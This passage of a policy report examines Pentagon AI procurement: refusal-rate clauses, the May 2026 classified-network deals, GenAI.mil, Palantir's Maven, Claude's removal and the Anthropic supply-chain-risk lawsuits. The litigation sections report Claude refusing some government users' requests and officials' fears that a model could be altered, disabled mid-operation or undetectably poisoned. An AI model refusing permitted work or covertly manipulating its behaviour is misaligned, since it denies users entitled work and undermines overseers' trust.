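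The released papers also revealed a dispute about refusals. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as questions about how to make a bomb. A contract limits what the customer may do, whereas a refusal stops the model from helping when someone asks. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle reported that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version.

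OpenAI denies this. Its spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement left it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

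According to both accounts, the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. One innocent explanation for the request is that bomb-disposal teams and military planners need answers that a chatbot should not give to the general public. But refusals matter more on classified networks, where a company may have no other way to influence how people use its model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

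Officials blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The section might give OpenAI real power to monitor or stop use, or almost none. Biddle found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but their classified agreements might still contain one, because The Intercept had not yet received them.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that more companies would put their AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first version of the announcement listed seven, and Oracle joined a few hours later. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and allow "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock" and keep its options open.

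Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He later said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that the change was "long overdue". She argued that people who can compare several models learn more quickly where each one goes wrong, and that using several also protects the Pentagon against lock-in.

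A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies in the announcement had contracts while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Officials gave no dates and did not say how much they would pay. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had the security authorisation they needed. The military was already using models from at least OpenAI and SpaceX, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported that the new agreements extended this use to everyday tasks.

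The Pentagon also did not list the products, though most are easy to guess. OpenAI and Google have their own models, and SpaceX acquired Grok when it merged with xAI earlier in 2026. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which suggests that they will mainly provide secure clouds, and Oracle probably will too. Nvidia's product is harder to guess, but SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the company offers tools for building AI systems and a family of open-weight language models as well as chips.

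Reflection is the only young company on the list. It plans to make open-weight models, and Nvidia is one of its backers. It had not yet released a model to the public when the Pentagon chose it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask which criteria Reflection had met and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives (Warren, 2026). She offered no evidence of such a discussion. There are ordinary reasons to back an unproven company, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the award was a bet on promising technology or a favour to a well-connected firm.

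Warren also asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical. Her office separately urged the companies to publish their contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

The limited public information about payments suggests that they are small so far. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government was a $3.5 million contract, separate from its prototype agreement. Viewing that contract in the government's database required logging in with a government account. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, much of the Pentagon's spending on AI has gone to Palantir and Anduril instead.

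### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offers commercial chatbots and operates at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Michael later recalled that staff had not known where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed, "so we just blew through that".

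At first GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude. OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that it was joining, but staff could not use ChatGPT there until 31 August, when Grok was also added. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both had by then passed the security checks for Level 5.

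Google was therefore the only AI supplier on the site for almost nine months. By April the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred system, according to DefenseScoop (2026). They chose the site rather than Gemini, so the decision did not tie them to Google. But many people learned to use AI at work with Google's product before its competitors' products were available there.

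Use grew quickly. Michael put the number of AI users at 80,000 in December 2025, and the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million two months later. The total reached 1.5 million in June and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week, the highest figure yet (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

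These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Most of the earlier ones seem to count everyone who had ever used the site, even once. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), but his number falls between the running totals for May and July, so it was probably a running total too. The September figure is better evidence of regular use because it covers a single week. ChatGPT and Grok had arrived less than a month earlier and may have attracted users, though use was already rising.

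Heavy use does not prove that the tools work well. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The same official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, although the Pentagon had counted hundreds of thousands there by May. Access may differ between offices, or the Pentagon may count very simple tools as agents. Warren criticised the Pentagon for citing usage as its only evidence of success.

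The site does make it easy to switch suppliers. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells staff they can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Someone who dislikes Gemini's answer can put the same question to ChatGPT without a new contract or security check. Figures for each chatbot's share of use since August would show whether Google's early start gave it a lasting advantage. If many users switched from Gemini within a few months, lock-in would look like a minor problem, at least for routine office work.

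### How much competition eight suppliers bring

The case for competition rests on the Pentagon's move, within a few months, from one frontier model on its classified networks to agreements with several model makers. Five of the eight companies (Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) were not among the four that won contracts in July 2025, so those early awards did not close the market to other companies. Oracle's late addition suggests that the list was not fixed. If the Pentagon does run open-weight models alongside closed ones, it will have an alternative that no supplier can withdraw.

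There is still less choice than there would be among eight direct competitors, because the companies do different jobs. Microsoft's cloud, for example, cannot replace Grok. Five of the eight make models that they could plausibly offer, and one of those five had nothing publicly available when it was chosen. The list includes all four leading American cloud companies but only one specialist chip designer, Nvidia, and omits AMD and Intel.

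Some of the companies also have stakes in one another. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Nvidia backs Reflection while offering models that may compete with Reflection's. Reflection will probably also have to rent classified computing from one of the cloud companies on the list, so its success could bring more business to that company and to Nvidia. The companies can still compete on price or quality, but a new entrant in one part of the market can strengthen an established firm in another.

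Most of the eight led their markets before they signed, so the Pentagon did not create this structure, and an agency that wants the best available technology will buy from market leaders. The agreements would add to that lead if experience on classified networks helped the same companies win the next contracts, or if the cost of authorisation kept others out. OpenAI's move from a prototype to classified work by amendment is some evidence for the first concern. The entry of five other companies counts against the second, although four of them are among the richest in the world and could easily afford the cost. Reflection would be a better test if it won a large production contract with a model that beat those of bigger rivals.

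The agreements have different implications for the fear of executive power. SOFX reported that Google employees, in a letter opposing the company's deal, warned that AI systems "can centralize power". The May agreements may have been a way to pressure Anthropic, since Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped they would lead the company to drop its objections. Large customers ordinarily bargain this way, but the government was bargaining over what the military may do with AI as well as over price.

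A restriction in one contract also doesn't apply to the others. OpenAI's clause on domestic surveillance covers only the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models, so if another supplier accepted looser terms, officials could give it the work that OpenAI's contract forbids. The terms may well vary, since one of the companies said that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to SecurityWeek. A limit on every supplier would have to come from Congress or the Pentagon's own rules.

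## Palantir's Army agreement and the removal of Claude from Maven

Staff who dislike one chatbot on GenAI.mil can open another, but Palantir would be much harder to replace because its software connects the military's data and thousands of people use it every day for their work. Two recent events help show how much harder. In 2025 the Army merged dozens of Palantir contracts into one long agreement, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its classified systems, including the one Palantir runs.

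### The Army agreement

The Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir on 31 July 2025. It sets prices and terms in advance, so any Army office can order the company's software without negotiating from scratch, and other parts of the Pentagon can use it too. The agreement lasts for up to ten years and has a ceiling of $10 billion (U.S. Army, 2025). It replaced 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones, some of which had gone through resellers that charged their own fees. The Army's chief information officer said the agreement would cover everything from the service's intelligence data platform to much smaller projects, according to Briefly's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger*.

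According to the announcement, the ceiling does not represent "any specific obligations or commitments". Offices pay for what they order, and an official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) said they could buy "a la carte".

The Army expects to save money through bulk discounts, fewer negotiations and the end of resellers' fees. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), an article from the Army's contracting command, puts the savings at up to $5.3 billion. That figure covers the Army's first 14 enterprise contracts, which replaced 118 older ones, and the article gives no separate estimate for Palantir. If the Palantir agreement is one of the 14, as the dates suggest, it replaced nearly two-thirds of the older contracts. The estimate comes from the organisation that promotes this way of buying.

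The agreement formally allows competition but gives Palantir some practical advantages. Lynch writes that orders beyond the work in the original contracts are subject to competition unless an official approves a justification for using a single supplier. An official who chooses Palantir can place an order at once, while a company without an enterprise agreement still has to negotiate. Volume discounts also make each further purchase from Palantir cheaper, and a newcomer has no past sales to count towards a discount.

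Other companies can also get enterprise agreements, which reduces the first advantage. But Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) pointed out that the Army had cancelled a planned $10 billion software competition only four months earlier. The best measure of the agreement's effect would be the share of new orders that Palantir wins against at least one other bidder. If most orders rely on single-supplier justifications, little of the promised competition will have happened.

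Palantir is becoming less dependent on governments. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.3 billion, 96 per cent more than a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). Commercial customers supplied $1.168 billion of that, according to a Chinese financial site's account of the results (金融界, 2026, *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会*). Governments around the world therefore supplied about $1.145 billion, or 49.5 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in 2025 (TickerLeague, *How Palantir (PLTR) Makes Money*). For the first time, Palantir earned more from American companies than from the US government, which paid it about $950 million (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

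The same figures imply that government revenue rose by about 80 per cent in a year, but its share of the total fell because commercial sales grew even faster. In June, analysts expected commercial customers to supply 61 per cent of revenue by 2030 (Jishnu, 2026). If they are right, Palantir will find it easier to refuse the Pentagon's terms, though the Pentagon may still find it just as hard to stop using Palantir.

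### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is software that much of the US military uses to find and select targets. Palantir took over as Project Maven's main industry partner after Google left in 2018. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank whose researchers saw unpublished Palantir documents.

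Maven first collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. Many of these sources use their own data formats because their makers did not design them to work together.

Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The target appears on a shared map along with friendly forces, and the software proposes weapons or aircraft that could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to arrive. A user can choose one, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to do the same work across eight or nine systems, moving the information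 between them by hand.

Palantir later added language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects Maven to whichever model it uses. Analysts can ask questions in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded, or build assistants for particular tasks. Maven used Claude for this until 2026. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn of CSET said that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons controls.

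The gains in speed seem very large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and a team of about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS also reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. But a faster system can also produce mistakes faster, and these figures don't show how often an analyst approved a wrong label.

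A competitor trying to replace Maven would probably find it easier to supply a good map and a good model than to rebuild the system's data connections and permissions. It would have to reconnect well over a hundred data sources and get security approval for each connection. It would also have to reproduce the permissions that control who can see what, including the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which Maven partly automates. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. A commander would be reluctant to return to that way of working, even for a few weeks.

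Users would also have to retrain. Maven had more than 20,000 of them in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. CSIS uses that claim to estimate a current total of about 80,000. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it an established place in the budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. This makes Maven harder to abandon, but it also gives Congress a clearer budget item to question.

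### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use unintentionally tested how hard it is to remove a model. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon set its own 180-day deadline, which expired around the start of September.

Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the prompts and workflows in Maven, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company would have to rebuild parts of its software (Jeans and Stone). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. The surrounding work was slower, because staff had to disconnect Claude from each tool separately and any replacement needed security approval. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and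 months and months".

Some people expected replacing Claude to take far longer than six months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying other systems for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported a similar warning from Pentagon users. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* cited sources who thought Grok might not be an equal replacement.

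In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and Palantir's other systems had switched "months ago" (Vincent). The Pentagon has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

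The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline but finished in about seven months, well under the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. The conditions were unusually favourable, though. OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to supply classified systems by the end of February, so the Pentagon already had willing suppliers. The order came from the president, which must have made the work a higher priority for many officials. Anthropic had also promised to help make the transition smooth, and an uncooperative supplier could have made the move considerably harder.

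Reports of disruption from Claude's removal are mostly anecdotal. Some staff went back to analysing large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, according to Circlo, and developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code. Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns* described some personnel as "slow-rolling" the change and continuing to build workflows with Claude. Their reluctance suggests they found it useful, but it doesn't show how much their work suffered without it.

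Michael says that performance improved, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He may be right, but he led the negotiations with Anthropic and has an interest in describing the move as a success. His comparison may also partly reflect the models' ages, since users who moved to the latest ChatGPT would probably have noticed an improvement over any model from the year before, including an earlier ChatGPT.

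Kahn worried most that staff might keep looking for Claude's errors after the switch and miss the new model's, a danger that user preference and speed don't measure. Every model makes its own mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to check. The Pentagon could test for this by comparing error rates on the same tasks before the change, in the first few weeks after it, and once staff were used to the replacement. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said language models had made targeting five times faster. If that is roughly right, even a short disruption should be visible in the Pentagon's records.

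### Dependence on a model and on a platform

The case is fairly good evidence against strong lock-in to a frontier model. Officials replaced Claude within months, even though it had been the only frontier model on the classified networks, it was popular, and the Pentagon was using it in a war. The Pentagon did depend on Claude at the time, and Michael conceded that he could not easily have turned on other models. Dependence on any one model has probably weakened since, because several now have access to the same networks and a second switch should take less work than the first.

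The removal of Claude is much weaker evidence about Palantir, which stayed in place throughout. The Pentagon could drop Claude quickly partly because it kept Palantir, so the data connections, permissions and analysts' map did not have to change. Palantir may even have made the switch easier, since it designed its software to work with different models, and it now offers Nvidia's open-weight models as well.

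This arrangement favours Palantir. OpenAI, Google and xAI now compete to supply models that the Pentagon knows it can replace, while Palantir controls the software those models have to work with. Anthropic first reached classified networks in 2024 through a partnership with Palantir. Palantir could make integration easier for a model maker it favoured, or ask for better terms in return for access. There is no sign that it has done either, and the Pentagon could insist on a particular model. But if the Pentagon wants models to compete, it also needs to know who decides which ones are available on the platform.

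Palantir's defenders can reasonably reply that competitors can sell tools that work with Maven, since the company recently published examples of it taking in detections from other firms' AI systems and drone sensors. The Pentagon has also changed Maven's main contractor before, when Google left, but the project was then only about a year old. A change now would affect tens of thousands of users and the ordering of strikes, so Google's departure mainly suggests that it is easier to change a platform early.

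The Pentagon could properly test how hard Maven is to replace by moving one command's work to a competing platform and recording the time, cost and errors. It could also run a second platform alongside Maven, though it would have to pay for both. Its position would be stronger if it owned the data connections and permission rules in a form that another company could use. If Palantir owns them, leaving could take years of work even if the Pentagon has full rights to its data.

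### The four-supplier cloud contract and a bill on competition

The Pentagon has taken a different approach to cloud computing by using several suppliers. In 2019 it chose Microsoft as the only supplier for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In December 2022 it replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, in which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

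The Army agreement makes it cheaper and quicker to buy one company's products, whereas the cloud contract lets an office compare four companies before committing. Competition should lower prices, and if one supplier fails or falls out with the government, three others already have contracts. The Pentagon has no comparable multi-supplier contract for platforms like Maven.

Having four suppliers helps an office less once it has chosen one. An office that has stored its data in Amazon's cloud and written software around Amazon's tools would have to copy the data, rewrite some of the software and get new security approvals to move to Oracle. Most Pentagon offices may therefore depend on a single cloud, even though the department has four. The contract also limits competition to four very large companies, so it does more to protect the Pentagon from a monopoly than to open the market to newcomers.

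Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024 to try to address both problems. The bill would have required the Pentagon to buy cloud services, data infrastructure and general-purpose AI models competitively. It would also have favoured systems that work across several clouds, protected the government's rights over its own data, and barred suppliers from using that data to train commercial products without permission. That version lapsed when the congressional session ended in January 2025 without a vote on it.

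For a system like Maven, the rules on data and compatibility would probably matter more than the rule on competition. A new contest achieves little if only the current supplier can connect to the data, because other companies will either stay away or add the cost of rebuilding everything to their bids. The main argument against such rules is that they take time and money. Officials might have to pay for compatibility they never use, and a company might charge more, or decline to sell, if it had to hand over work it regards as its own. That cost seems easier to justify for a large, long-lived system than for a six-month trial.

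### Sales in Europe

American allies are buying the same platform. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025 for the command that runs its military operations, about six months after it set out what it needed. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Palantir, under which the company said it would invest up to £1.5 billion there. The Ministry of Defence later gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding.

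Allies who use the same software can exchange targets and maps more easily, which is a good military reason to share a platform. But each new user gives the others a reason to stay. European governments also face a risk that the US Army does not, because their supplier has to obey American law and a future president could restrict its sales to them or its support. Microsoft's suspension of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email account is an example of what that might look like.

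France has tried to keep a domestic alternative. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that makes language models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and software, which they are to run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral has released many of its models with open weights, and the French forces could keep using those even if the company failed or a foreign buyer took it over.

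This protects France from losing access to a model, but the Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that models are easier to replace than other suppliers. It gives less protection against losing those other suppliers. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and France's domestic intelligence service still used Palantir. The service had first hired Palantir in 2016, after the Paris terrorist attacks, as a stopgap until a French product was ready. It renewed the contract for another three years in the same month that the armed forces signed with Mistral.

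## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

In early 2026 the Pentagon said it worried that Anthropic might fail it on orders from the company's own managers, and declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. European governments have a similar worry about American suppliers, except that the orders would come from Washington. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the US government, and four weeks later an appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in its favour.

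The lawsuits produced unusually good evidence about the government's power over AI companies, because officials had to explain their reasons to judges and hand over their emails.

### From security clearance to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. That summer officials authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work and awarded Anthropic its prototype agreement. They recorded no concern about supply-chain risk during this time.

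Anthropic had always set limits on military use, though it had loosened them. By January 2026 it let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and fire on it without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

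The limits became a problem in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended this demand to all suppliers. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was therefore not a special target at that stage.

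Dario Amodei and Emil Michael negotiated by email from December to early March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons, for different reasons. Amodei thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a legal use might still be an abuse. He objected to the weapons uses because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models might eventually resolve that objection, but resolving the one on surveillance would require new legislation. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

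Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns. He did not say that Claude was unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

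Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. They conflict less than they seem to, since a customer can badly need a product and also fear that the supplier will withhold it. But the Pentagon would hardly force a company to supply software if it expected the company to sabotage that software. The Defense Production Act threat therefore suggests that Hegseth feared a refusal more than sabotage, although the laws he went on to use mainly address sabotage.

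Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of invoking the Act, so no court has tested whether the Act can override a supplier's terms of use. The two limits were contract terms, so an order to drop them would have demanded less of Anthropic than an order to rebuild its model. It would not have changed what the company had trained Claude to refuse.

### The orders of 27 February to 6 March

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

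The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He went further than the president, declaring that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

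Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed Claude by the following week.

The formal reasons came after the announcement. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while the appeals court dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order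 covered defence contractors' work for the Pentagon as well as the Pentagon's own systems.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress wrote the older of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global supply chain had left military computers open to attack. The law covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, such as those for intelligence and commanding forces. It concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it.

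The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018, and other agencies can use it too. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person's purpose must be to spy through the product or to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. "Any person" can include an American company that nobody considers an enemy, and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert".

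Both laws require an official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which alternatives it considered. Section 4713 requires the Pentagon to warn the supplier and hear its response before excluding it, although officials can postpone these steps when national security is urgently at stake. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out that officials had rarely used § 4713 and that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

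Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under § 4713. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

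The final rulings split much as the earlier ones had. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, but she rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and cleared some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the § 4713 designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

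Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws, and a company that does not meet the narrower definition of a risk may still meet the wider one. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other agencies cannot use the president's order to exclude Anthropic, and military contractors can still deal with the company outside their Pentagon work.

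But the judges also disagreed about why officials acted, which the statutes' different definitions cannot explain. The D.C. Circuit's view does not bind Lin, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That court paused the government's appeal of her March injunction, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit could still reject her reading of events, which would remove much of the protection Anthropic has left.

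### Whether Claude was a security risk

The government's technical case changed as the lawsuits went on. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. It said any change would require a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before use. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risks of updates.

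The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude in ways that testing would miss. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at the hearing on 19 May, Katsas told the lawyers to forget the heated rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

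This argument is serious because nobody can tell for certain from a large model's parameters how it will behave in every situation, and a commander cannot easily plan around software that may refuse a task. But the same is true of other companies' models, and the government accepted in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its rivals. Lin found no basis for distrusting Anthropic beyond its public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude.

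The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had better grounds. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation already under way. This left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

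Lin had been less concerned about similar incidents. In one, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the military incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software supplier. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that the company had no objection.

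These incidents are reasonable evidence that Anthropic could be a difficult supplier, but very weak evidence that it would sabotage its own product. The D.C. Circuit case therefore depends heavily on how broadly the court reads "otherwise manipulate". If training a product to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, nearly every leading AI developer does so, and a defence secretary could probably make a similar case against any of them.

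Critics have attacked this wide reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

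Henderson agreed with Anthropic that the law did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide whether it also violated the company's right to free speech, as law professor Eugene Volokh explained in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

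### A supplier's veto and a judge's competence

Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's main evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions. The arrangement was more flexible than a flat ban, but it would also have made a military decision depend on reaching a company executive.

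Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

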